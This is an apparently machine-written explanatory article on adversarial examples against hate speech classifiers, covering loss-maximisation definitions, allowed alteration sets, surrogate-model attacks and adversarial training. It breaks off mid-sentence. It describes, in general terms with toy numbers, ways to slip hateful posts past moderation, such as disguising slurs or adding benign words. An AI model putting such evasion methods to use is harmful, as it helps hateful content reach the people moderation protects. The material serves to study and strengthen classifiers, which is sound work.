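# Adversarial examples against hate speech classifiers: the formal definition and the limits on allowed changes

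## Hate speech classifiers and the inputs that fool them

A hate speech classifier is a program that scores a text for hateful or offensive content and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Social media platforms and news sites use such programs because they receive more posts than moderators can read. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective, a free scoring service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, received 500 million requests a day at its peak.

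A hateful post becomes an adversarial example when someone alters it so that the classifier no longer flags it but readers still understand it as hateful. Formally, researchers fix a set of allowed alterations and search it for the one that most increases the classifier's loss, a measure of its error. This definition came from work on images, where the allowed set is fairly easy to state, but it is much harder to state for text.

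### From text to score

A program first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or single characters, and turns them into vectors, which are lists of numbers. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple version for tweets. It counts single words and runs of two or three words, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and feeds the result to a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the products. Newer classifiers give each token its own vector, which a neural network adjusts according to the surrounding tokens.

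A word-based classifier has a fixed vocabulary and replaces every word outside it with the same placeholder. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested five classifiers on tweets that were offensive but not hateful, and only one seemed to do well. Its vocabulary was so small that, on average, over 40% of the words in each tweet became the placeholder, which the classifier had learned to associate with harmless text.

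A toy logistic classifier shows the remaining steps. It starts from −2 and adds 3 for a certain slur, 1 for the name of the group that the slur targets, and 0 for every other token. A hateful post with both words gets the total z = −2 + 3 + 1 = 2. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts this total into a score between 0 and 1, which is the classifier's probability for the label "hateful". The score here is 0.88, above the threshold of 0.5, so the classifier flags the post.

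The loss, ℓ(f(x), y), is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier f gives to the correct label y of the text x. For this post it is −ln 0.88, or 0.13. If the writer disguises the slur so that it falls outside the vocabulary, it adds nothing to the total, which drops to −1. The score then falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The classifier lets the post through, although a reader would still recognise the slur.

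The loss changes smoothly, but the decision changes only when the score crosses the threshold. A moderator who had set the threshold at 0.9 would have let the original post through as well, with the same loss of 0.13. Operators choose their thresholds, and the same score can correspond to different probabilities of toxicity on different platforms. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a collection with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in such a collection, it would mean about an 8% chance on a forum where 1% of comments are toxic.

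### Labels, and the line between hateful and offensive

People assign the correct label used in the loss. Davidson and colleagues collected about 25,000 tweets containing at least one term from a crowd-sourced list of hateful terms, and had three or more paid workers label each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The instructions defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or is meant to demean, humiliate or insult its members. The researchers also told the workers that no single word determines the label. People may quote a slur from rap lyrics, for instance, or use one within their own group. By majority vote, the workers labeled 5% of the tweets hate speech and 76% offensive language. They unanimously labeled only 1.3% hate speech.

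Their classifier also had trouble with this distinction. Across all three categories, its precision (the share of its labels that were right) was 0.91 and its recall (the share of each category it found) was 0.90. For hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall was 0.61. The classifier tended to miss hateful statements without slurs, and some of the tweets it wrongly labeled hateful merely contained several offensive words.

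Much of this difficulty lies in the labels. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts with three annotators each. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, every annotator found the post either hateful or offensive, and they disagreed only about which. Annotators also marked the words that justified their choice, and pairs who disagreed about the label often marked much the same words, sometimes exactly the same ones. Carelessness does not seem to explain this pattern. Different personal thresholds for hatred would produce it, though with three annotators per post Muhumuza and colleagues cannot rule out noise.

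They then trained a classifier on the majority labels. It matched the label on 80% of the unanimous posts and 58% of the disputed ones. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because at least one annotator rejected the majority label on each disputed post, and the classifier's wrong answer may match that annotator's. Its errors at the boundary between hateful and offensive posts are more worrying, because its average confidence on them was still 0.71.

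The label also depends on who assigns it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites a finding by Waseem that amateurs label more text as hate speech than experts do, even when both groups receive training. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) notes that in political posts it is also hard to tell hostility towards a group from criticism of a policy. Published datasets preserve little evidence of these disagreements. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that most of them merge the annotations into a single label, 48 of them by simple majority, and that more than half report nothing about who the annotators were. The same disagreement arises over whether an altered post is still hateful.

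### Classifiers in use in 2026

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, compared most of the current kinds of hate speech classifier. Several were fine-tuned encoders, which are language models such as BERT that developers train first on general text and then on labelled posts. Others were moderation services from OpenAI and Google, which receive text over the internet and return scores, while the companies keep the models.

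Becker and colleagues also prompted a general language model, GPT-5-mini, to label their data as "hate", "non-hate" or "not applicable". A classifier used to moderate a site performs the same task. On texts written by other language models and labelled by people, its accuracy in distinguishing hate from non-hate was 0.866, equal to that of TweetHate, the best encoder in the study they were replicating. It found 92% of the hateful texts, and 82% of the texts it labelled hateful had also been labelled hateful by people. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, varied with the target and was 0.96 for texts about Christians and 0.75 for texts about Asian people. These texts were machine-written, however, and Becker and colleagues cite other work in which prompted models often lag behind fine-tuned encoders on real-world data.

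Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February. On a *Discourse Google Perspective API* support thread, forum operators are already advising each other to switch to general language models.

Much of the research on fooling classifiers targeted Perspective, which scores toxicity rather than hatred of a group. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. Gröndahl and colleagues raised the score of "You are great" from 0.03 to 0.82 by inserting a common curse word. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which rescoring a well-known set of prompts with a later version cut the number rated toxic by 49%. An attack result against Perspective therefore applies only to the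 version running when the attack was tested, and nobody will be able to repeat it after December.

### The same-distribution assumption

Training adjusts a classifier's weights until the average loss on the training data is small. Developers then expect a small loss in use as well, but this follows only if the new texts come from the same data distribution D, meaning the probabilities with which texts and their labels occur in a given setting. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) write the aim of training as minimising the expected loss over D, and observe that this aim does not account for an adversary. The expected loss weights each text by its probability, so a disguised spelling that appears once in a million posts contributes only a millionth of its loss. The classifier can therefore be badly wrong about that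 spelling while the expected loss barely rises.

The assumption often fails without any adversary. Davidson and colleagues drew only tweets that contained a term from their list, but live posts are not filtered this way. Gröndahl and colleagues trained a network on tweets labelled for racism and sexism and got an F1 score of 0.83 on other tweets from the same collection, but 0.14 on comments from Wikipedia. Part of that drop must come from the labels, since the Wikipedia annotators were looking for personal attacks. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) describes both kinds of failure in the same terms. A model is trained on data from a distribution D and applied to data from a different one, D′, which may arise naturally or through deliberate changes to the input.

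People who evade a classifier deliberately adapt their texts to it, a problem that builders of email filters met early. *"In vivo" spam filtering* notes that spammers have a strong interest in making spam indistinguishable from ordinary mail. They change their texts whenever the filters improve. Someone who wants to get a hateful post past a classifier is in the same position and may try several versions before one passes, so the classifier's mistakes partly determine which texts it receives.

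### Adversarial examples in images, and why text differs

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the first adversarial examples to spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and shortly afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a simple filter while leaving it readable. The term "adversarial examples" came later, from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found one for every image they tried, and it was usually too slight to notice.

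Random noise is much less effective at fooling a classifier than a distortion fitted to it. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet the classifier still labeled about half correctly. It labeled none correctly when the distortion was fitted to it, even though that distortion was roughly a sixteenth as large. Many of these fitted images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

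Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks behave linearly enough for many small changes to add up to a large effect. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the products. Shifting every pixel by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, increases the sum by ε × m × n, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. The gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel changes, gives the direction in which to shift. With ε set to a quarter of the range from black to white, one such step gave a simple digit classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

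None of this transfers directly to text because, as Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) stress in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, text is discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a similarly slight change to a word. Shifting the vector that represents a token usually produces a vector that matches no token, so it can't be typed into a post. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) adds that there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences. For images, "no pixel moves by more than ε" is a usable rule, and a small ε all but guarantees that the picture still shows the same thing. In text, changing one word out of twenty is a small change by any count, yet it can reverse the meaning if the word is "not".

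Readers can also see every ordinary change to a text. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) contrasts this with changes to pixels, which can be too small to see. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers on text typically require a change to keep the meaning instead of requiring it to be invisible. Whether the meaning is kept is much harder to check, and for hateful posts the answer depends on annotators, who disagree with one another.

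### White-box and black-box access

How an attacker searches for an adversarial example depends on what they know. A white-box attacker has access to the classifier's internals and can use them to compute gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also counts knowledge of the training data as part of white-box access. It says the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker sees only the classifier's outputs. Biggio and Roli caution against taking "black box" too literally, since an attacker always knows what the system is for and roughly what it responds to.

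Black-box attackers also differ in how much output they get. Perspective returns a number for every text, so its users can tell whether a change helped a little. Someone who posts on a platform may learn only whether the post stayed up. The usual workaround is to train a surrogate classifier on similar data, attack it with full access, and use it to prepare texts for the real target. This relies on the discovery by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples made for one model can also fool another, though how often they do varies widely. In their tests on handwritten digits, the share of images made for one model that fooled another ranged from 2% to 87%.

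## The definition: the allowed change that raises the loss most

Whatever access attackers have, they need a quantity to push up and a limit on what they may change. For inputs that are lists of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, the usual definition combines the two:

max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)

The original input is x and its correct label is y. The classifier f stays fixed because the attack comes after training. The attacker adds the perturbation δ, a list of numbers as long as x, to x number by number. Δ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. ℓ(f(x + δ), y) is the loss on the altered input, and "max" is the highest value of this loss over all δ in Δ. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, constructs an adversarial example by solving for the perturbation that reaches this value.

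Mądry and colleagues point out in their lecture notes that an attacker changes the input to raise the loss while the classifier's weights stay fixed, whereas training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed examples.

The formula measures the loss on the altered input against y, the original input's label, even if y is no longer correct. If Δ let an attacker turn a hateful post into a recipe, the loss could be very high, although the classifier would be right to let the recipe through. The choice of Δ therefore matters a great deal. The lecture notes describe this choice as domain-specific and mention limits on how much each pixel may change, as well as small rotations and shifts of the picture. In their tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter list similar options and call the choice "an important question (that we put aside)".

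### The definition for texts

Since nobody can add a small number to a token, the definition for texts drops δ and compares whole texts:

max over x′ in A(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y)

Here x′ is a complete altered text, and A(x) is the allowed set, meaning all altered versions of x that count as legitimate attacks. If A(x) contains x itself, as it normally does, the maximum is at least the original loss. The vector definition is the special case in which A(x) consists of every x + δ with δ in Δ.

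The definition uses a set A(x), rather than one Δ for all texts, for two reasons. First, the possible changes depend on the words in the post, since a writer can only disguise a slur that is there. Second, changes can alter the text's length. A misspelt word may break into three tokens where the original was one, and then x cannot be subtracted from x′ number by number.

The toy classifier from the previous section starts at −2 and adds 3 for the slur and 1 for the group's name. Suppose the writer may disguise either word or both, and readers still understand the result. A(x) then has four members. The loss is 0.13 for the original, 0.31 with only the group's name disguised, 1.31 with only the slur disguised, and 2.13 with both disguised. The maximum is therefore 2.13, but it would be 1.31 if the rules allowed only one disguised word.

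This set has only four members, so anyone can check them all, but real sets are much larger. A post of twenty words with five permitted alternatives for each word has 6^20 versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Attackers can check only some of these, so the highest loss they find is a lower bound on the true maximum, as *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains for searches over images. A failed search does not show that the classifier is safe on that set.

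### A case with an exact answer

For most classifiers nobody can write the maximum as a formula. A linear classifier with the logistic loss is an exception, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to build intuition. Let y be +1 for a hateful text and −1 for any other. The classifier computes w·x + b, where w is its list of weights, w·x is the sum of each weight times the matching number in x, and b is a constant. For either label, the logistic function then gives the correct one a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), so the loss is

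ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

The quantity y(w·x + b) is the margin. It is positive when the classifier is right at a threshold of 0.5, and the loss falls as the margin grows.

Now let the attacker change every number in x by at most ε. The perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), which is the sum of the terms y × wᵢ × δᵢ, one for each position i. The attacker wants the margin as low as possible. Each δᵢ appears in only one term, so the attacker can minimise the terms one at a time. The lowest value of a term is −ε|wᵢ|, which the attacker gets by moving δᵢ the full distance ε against the sign of y × wᵢ. Together these moves lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The worst loss is therefore

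ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁))

The formula Goodfellow and colleagues published also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y. This is correct for y = +1, but for y = −1 it would make the attack reduce the loss.

If w = (2, −1), b = 0 and a hateful text has x = (1, 0.5), the margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the loss is 0.201. With ε = 0.2, the perturbation that raises the loss most is (−0.2, 0.2), which moves x to (0.8, 0.7). Since ‖w‖₁ = 3, the margin falls by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, from 1.5 to 0.9, and the loss rises to 0.341.

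The perturbation does modest damage when x has two numbers, but it can do severe damage when x is an image with hundreds of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered images, and 99% after the worst perturbation with ε = 0.25, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

### The highest loss and the decision threshold

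In the worked example, the allowed change that raises the loss most lowers the classifier's score for "hateful" from 0.82 to 0.71. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 still flags the post, so the allowed set contains no adversarial example. With a threshold of 0.8, the same change gets the post through. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, warn that none of their methods guarantees a misclassified image, though they call all the resulting images "adversarial".

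With only two labels, the highest loss in A(x) determines whether an adversarial example exists. The loss rises whenever the probability of the correct label falls, so each threshold corresponds to a fixed loss. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses a hateful post once the loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693. If the classifier still catches the member of A(x) with the highest loss, it catches every other member too.

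With three or more labels, the input with the highest loss may be one that the classifier gets right, even when it gets another allowed input wrong, as Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) show in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Suppose a classifier chooses between "hate speech", "offensive" and "neither", and a hateful post has two allowed alterations. For the first, the classifier gives 36% to hate speech and 32% to each of the other labels, so its label is correct and the loss is 1.02. For the second, it gives 45% to hate speech, 50% to offensive and 5% to neither, so its label is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. An attacker who maximises the loss would choose the first alteration and report that the attack had failed.

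Robey and colleagues suggest maximising a wrong label's score minus the correct label's score instead. For each wrong label, the attacker looks for the input in the set that makes this difference largest. If the largest difference across all wrong labels is positive, the classifier is wrong on that input; otherwise, the set contains no adversarial example. Their proof is for vectors, but the argument also applies to a set of texts.

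Researchers still maximise the loss because it rises as a post gets closer to being misclassified, so a search can use it to tell whether a change helps. The error is either 0 or 1, and it does not change when a post moves only halfway to the threshold. But attacks that maximise the loss can make a classifier with several labels look more robust than it is.

### Three other definitions

Szegedy and colleagues search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, which requires no preset limit and gives a distance instead of a loss. In the linear example the distance is 1.5/3 = 0.5, because the margin reaches zero when ε reaches 0.5. The two definitions agree on whether an attack exists, since an allowed change of up to ε can flip the label only if ε is at least this smallest distance. *Adversarial Attack* (Chan, 2020) states that these two forms, and a third that adds a penalty for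 the size of the change, give the same optimal value once their limits match. Chan's "loss" is the difference between two labels' scores, so it avoids the problem that Robey and colleagues found.

The smallest-change definition is hard to apply to text because there is no good measure of distance between sentences. Defining A(x) only requires deciding whether each altered text is allowed. That decision can be based on a distance, such as a limit of two changed letters, or on the judgment of human readers.

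Kurakin and colleagues define an adversarial example A relative to a clean example C that a system M classifies correctly, so that M(C) = y. A is "perceptually indistinguishable" from C, but M(A) ≠ y. This matches the allowed-set definition if the set contains exactly the inputs that people can't tell from C. In practice, they instead limited how much each pixel could change. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, most of their experiments allowed changes of at most 16, which people see as slight noise if they notice them at all. With a limit of 128, their simplest method made pictures unrecognisable to people too.

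*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) defines adversarial examples by the mistake they cause. It counts an image as misclassified when the output differs from the label people gave the unaltered image. The paper rejects the requirement that the change be imperceptible, because nobody could then make an adversarial example for a human: a change that alters what a person sees is by definition perceptible.

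Taken literally, Kurakin's requirement that a change be indistinguishable would allow little in hate speech beyond identical-looking letters from other alphabets and characters with no width. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) adopt his definition, including this requirement, in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*. Yet their examples of attacks include replacing an insult with a milder word and rewriting a threat as a euphemism, changes that any reader can see. Elsewhere they require that the altered post keep its meaning, a different condition that fits their examples better.

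Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argue that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. This holds for ordinary rewording, though lookalike letters are a small exception. Their definition uses only yes-or-no conditions. A goal function G(F, x′) is true if the altered text x′ makes the model F produce the result the attacker wants. Each constraint C₁ to Cₙ compares x′ with the original text x and is true if the change is acceptable, for instance because it keeps the meaning. An adversarial example must satisfy the goal and every constraint.

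Together, the constraints describe A(x), the set of texts that pass all of them. If the goal is a wrong label, Morris and colleagues count the same texts as adversarial examples as the allowed-set definition does, but they don't rank them. Maximising the loss also distinguishes a post that barely gets past the threshold from one that the classifier labels harmless with high confidence. This ranking matters for training but isn't needed to count successful attacks. The yes-or-no version has the advantage of separating how well the attacker searched from how much the rules allowed, which a single success figure mixes together.

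### Targets and directions

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Kurakin and colleagues had a practical reason to distinguish them. On a collection with a thousand kinds of object, untargeted attacks often produced dull mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They therefore also tried to make the classifier choose the label that it had considered least likely. In a targeted attack the attacker minimises the loss for the wanted label t instead of maximising the loss for the correct one:

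min over x′ in A(x) of ℓ(f(x′), t)

Targeted and untargeted attacks are the same when there are only two labels, because there is only one wrong answer. They differ when the labels are "hate speech", "offensive" and "neither". The alteration above that raised "offensive" to 50% would count as an untargeted success, but a platform that also removes offensive posts would still take the post down. Someone who wants the post to stay up needs the classifier to choose "neither", which it gave only 5%.

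A classifier with two labels can fail in two directions, and the correct label y determines which one the formula describes. If the text is hateful, the attacker lowers its score until the classifier misses it, and if the text is innocent, the attacker raises its score until the classifier flags it. Chai and colleagues consider only missed hate, and reason that a user has no incentive to alter a post that already gets through. This reasoning fits people trying to evade moderation, but a developer testing a classifier may also want to search in the other direction, as Gröndahl and colleagues did when they added a curse word to a compliment.

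Raising the threshold lowers the loss at which a classifier misses a hateful text and raises the loss at which it flags an innocent one. At a threshold of 0.9, it misses a hateful text once the loss exceeds 0.105, but flags an innocent text only when the loss reaches 2.30. An attack could therefore raise the loss far more on innocent texts than on hateful ones and still cause more missed hateful texts than false alarms.

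### Word vectors that match no word

An attacker with access to a classifier's internals can still use the vector definition by adding δ to the token vectors. The resulting vectors usually match no token, so the calculated loss can differ from the loss on real texts.

Suppose that x = (1, 0.5) from the linear example is the vector for a one-word post, and that the vocabulary has only two other words, at (0.2, 0.6) and (1.6, −0.4). The worst perturbation with ε = 0.2 led to (0.8, 0.7), but no word has that vector. The classifier looks up its vectors in a table of these three words, so no typed post can make it process that point. Replacing the point with the nearest word just gives back the original. Neither of the other words is within 0.2 of x, so the highest loss a real post can produce within the limit is 0.201, the loss of the unaltered post, rather than the 0.341 at (0.8, 0.7).

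A larger vocabulary does not remove the difficulty, because posts of a given length can still produce only finitely many vector sequences. The region around each sequence contains infinitely many points, almost all of which match no text.

The same limit can also exclude changes that matter. If the word at (0.2, 0.6) is a misspelling that readers easily recognise, it belongs in A(x). With this word, the classifier's score is 0.45 and its loss is 0.80, so it doesn't flag the post. But the word's first number differs from the original by 0.8, four times the limit. In this example, the vector calculation overstates the danger from small perturbations and leaves out the attack that works.

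Vector perturbations are still useful if the region is large enough to include every text in A(x). The highest loss in the region is then an upper bound on the loss for those texts. In this example, ε would have to be 0.8, and the formula gives a worst loss of 1.24, well above the misspelling's loss of 0.80. Because the bound can be higher than the loss of any allowed text, a test based on it would reject some classifiers that no allowed text can fool.

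### Robust risk and the min-max problem

So far the maximum has concerned one text. To judge a whole classifier, researchers average it over the data distribution D. Zhang, Tian and colleagues, in *Semantic Aggregated Adversarial Training Framework for Hate Speech Detection*, an article in the *INFORMS Journal on Computing*, use this average for classifiers of hateful posts. Their *Online Supplement* writes it as

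R_adv(θ) = E over (x, y) from D of [ max over δ in S of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the classifier's weights, E is the average over texts and labels drawn from D, and S is the set called Δ above. This average is the robust risk. For texts, the inner part becomes the maximum of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) over x′ in A(x).

Rare disguises barely affect the ordinary expected loss, but in the robust risk a disguise counts for every post in which the rules allow it. If 5% of posts resemble the toy post with the slur, and the writer may disguise only the slur, these posts contribute 0.05 × 0.13, or about 0.007, to the expected loss. They contribute 0.05 × 1.31, or about 0.066, to the robust risk, however rarely anyone has used the disguise. D determines how often the original texts occur, but x′ need not be likely.

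Minimising the robust risk over the weights gives the min-max problem:

min over θ of E over (x, y) from D of [ max over x′ in A(x) of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) ]

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) built their work on images around the vector version of this problem and traced its form to Abraham Wald's 1939 work in statistics. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains a classifier to withstand it. Adversarial training tries to solve both together.

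Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the developer chooses the weights first and the attacker responds to them. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes this as letting the attacker move second, with full knowledge of the classifier. This assumption is pessimistic for a platform that keeps its model secret, but a classifier that does well under it does not depend on secrecy.

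For the linear classifier, the inner problem already has an exact answer, so training means choosing w and b to minimise the average of ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁)). The term ε‖w‖₁ discourages large weights, much like the common penalty on ‖w‖₁ added to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues note that an ordinary penalty applies at full strength however well the classifier does, whereas this term is inside the exponential and has little effect on examples with a large margin.

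Mądry, Makelov and colleagues say that a classifier with almost no robust risk is perfectly robust to the attacks in the set. The guarantee is weaker at larger values because the risk is an average. With two labels and a threshold of 0.5, every text with an allowed version that the classifier gets wrong has a worst loss of at least 0.693. A robust risk of 0.07 therefore means that at most about 10% of texts have such a version. We can't tell from the risk which texts these are, and they could all be hateful.

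Hateful posts are usually a small minority, so an average over all posts can hide just this failure. A common remedy is to give each text i in a training set of N texts a weight ωᵢ, larger for the hateful ones, and to minimise

(1/N) × the sum over i of ωᵢ × max over δᵢ in S of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

In the supplement, Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes overfitting more likely, meaning that the classifier does worse on new texts than on its training texts. Their upper bound on this gap grows with ε and with the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If 50 of 1,000 posts are hateful and the weights make each group count for half of the total, the part of the bound that depends on the weights and ε is about 2.3 times as large as with equal weights. This gives a reason to expect overfitting when a few heavily weighted posts also have large allowed sets, although a larger upper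 bound does not prove a larger gap. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the classifier to keep the vectors of hateful and other posts further apart.

However, their theory and tests use different sets of allowed changes. The supplement describes S as typically a limit on the size of δ, while the attacks in the experiments misspell or replace words. As the three-word vocabulary showed, such a change can lie far outside a small region around the original vectors. A low robust risk on that region would therefore not by itself guarantee a good result in the tests.

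## Why the allowed set must be tied to the data distribution

The definition of an adversarial example works with any allowed set, even one that contains every text. But researchers who work on text can't put aside the choice of allowed set the way Mądry and Kolter did for images. Without any restriction, the search for the highest loss tends to end at texts that the classifier labels correctly, or for which nobody could say what the correct label is.

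### One post and five alterations

This example uses a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up one weight per word and ignores word order. The total starts at −2. The name of a certain group adds 1, an abusive word adds 3.5, a milder word adds 0.5, and "love" subtracts 2. Words outside the classifier's vocabulary add 0. The logistic function turns the total into a score, as before. The original post consists of the group's name and the abusive word, and readers agree that it is hateful. The losses below all use the original label, "hateful".

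| Text | Total | Score | Loss | Readers' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | hateful |
| Original with "love" added | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | hateful |
| Group name and milder word | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | disputed |
| Group name and misspelt abusive word | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | hateful |
| Two strings of random letters | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | none |
| "love" alone | −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | harmless |

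The word "love" alone has the highest loss, but it is harmless, like the recipe in the previous section, and the classifier correctly lets it through. If texts can be any length, the loss has no maximum, because each additional "love" lowers the total by 2.

Suppose, then, that an altered text must not acquire a different label. This excludes "love", and the random letters take its place with a loss of 2.13. Readers can't call them hateful or harmless, and 0.12 is just the score the classifier gives when it recognises no word. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) covers such inputs. Its labelling function O, which represents human judgment, returns either a label or the symbol ⊥ for an input that people cannot label. Random letters get ⊥, so they are excluded too, because there is no correct answer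 against which to measure a loss.

At a threshold of 0.5 (a loss of 0.693), the classifier misses both the version with the misspelling and the version with the milder word. But readers may well judge the milder version to be rude and no longer hateful, a distinction on which the HateXplain annotators often disagreed. If so, the classifier is right not to flag it, and only the misspelled version is an adversarial example.

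Whether the misspelling counts depends on the texts that people write in the setting in question. On a site where nobody misspells the word, a rule against implausible texts would remove it. The worst remaining loss would be 0.47, and the classifier would pass the test because it still flags that text. On a forum where people misspell the word all the time, the misspelling stays in the set and the classifier fails. Neither the classifier nor the post has changed. (If readers had judged the milder version hateful, the classifier would have failed in both places.)

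### Training against a set that is too large

An unrestricted set does more damage in training than in testing. Suppose that A(x) contains every text for every x, and that a share q of posts is hateful. For each hateful post, the worst allowed text is the one with the lowest score anywhere, s_min. For each harmless post, it is the one with the highest score anywhere, s_max. The robust risk is then

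−q ln(s_min) − (1 − q) ln(1 − s_max)

Raising s_min or lowering s_max reduces this risk, so the best classifier gives every text the same score. The best common score is q. If 5% of posts are hateful, the classifier scores everything at 0.05, has a robust risk of 0.20 and flags nothing. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses such a constant classifier as its extreme case. The classifier is perfectly robust because no change to the input can alter its output, but it is useless for telling classes apart.

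The sets that researchers use are much smaller than this, but some are still too large. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two ways for a classifier to fail near an input x. It can change its decision although the true label has stayed the same, which is the usual adversarial example. Or it can keep its decision although the true label has changed. They call an input x* of this second kind an invariance adversarial example, and require that

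f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), O(x*) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

where f(x) here means the label that the classifier chooses. If the allowed set contains such inputs, adversarial training rewards the classifier for giving them the old label, which is now wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had been mathematically proven to keep its correct label on 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They wrote a program that pushes an image towards the nearest image of a different digit while staying within that limit, and asked people to label 100 of the altered images. The classifier gave 96 of them their original label, but its labels matched the people's on only 63%. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, and on those the labels matched 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof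 was correct, but it covered many images that no longer showed the original digit.

The study also tested a classifier trained without any defence. On images that people read as a different digit after changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, it agreed with the new label 33% of the time. A classifier trained to withstand changes within the same limit never agreed with the new label. These two figures come from only about 20 images, but all the defended classifiers in the study did worse than the undefended one on label-changing alterations.

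Researchers have found the same effect in text. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) examined language models that decide whether one sentence follows from another or whether two sentences are paraphrases. Training the models with a guarantee against synonym swaps made them more robust to those swaps, but also more likely to miss the change in meaning when an attacker replaced a word with its antonym. These tasks differ from hate speech detection, but a hate speech classifier also has to notice when one word reverses a sentence's meaning.

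An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the problem. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to standard datasets being too tidy. In the digit dataset, for instance, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether an image shows an 8, and small changes hardly affect that number, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. A collection of posts could easily have a similar feature. If nearly every training post that names a certain group is hateful, a classifier can rely on the name alone. It will then resist every disguise that leaves the name in place and do well on held-out posts from the same collection, but it will also flag posts that praise the group.

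An allowed set that is too large can also distort theoretical results. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, dispute an argument by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness conflict. The attacker in that argument may change the true label, so some of the classifier's supposed errors are correct answers. Stutz and colleagues therefore doubt that the argument applies to real data.

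### Keeping the label or the meaning

The simplest repair is to admit only texts with the original label:

A(x) = {x′ : O(x′) = O(x)}

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls a change "semantic" if it alters the true label and "nuisance" if it does not. In these terms, this set allows every nuisance change. It excludes "love" and the random letters, but if x is hateful, it contains every hateful text in the language. All hateful posts then have the same allowed set and the same maximum, which is the classifier's worst mistake on any hateful text, so the attacker's starting post no longer matters.

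The formula also assumes that each text has one true label. Stutz and colleagues use probabilities instead. In their definition, x′ is an adversarial example for an input with label y if the classifier gets it wrong but

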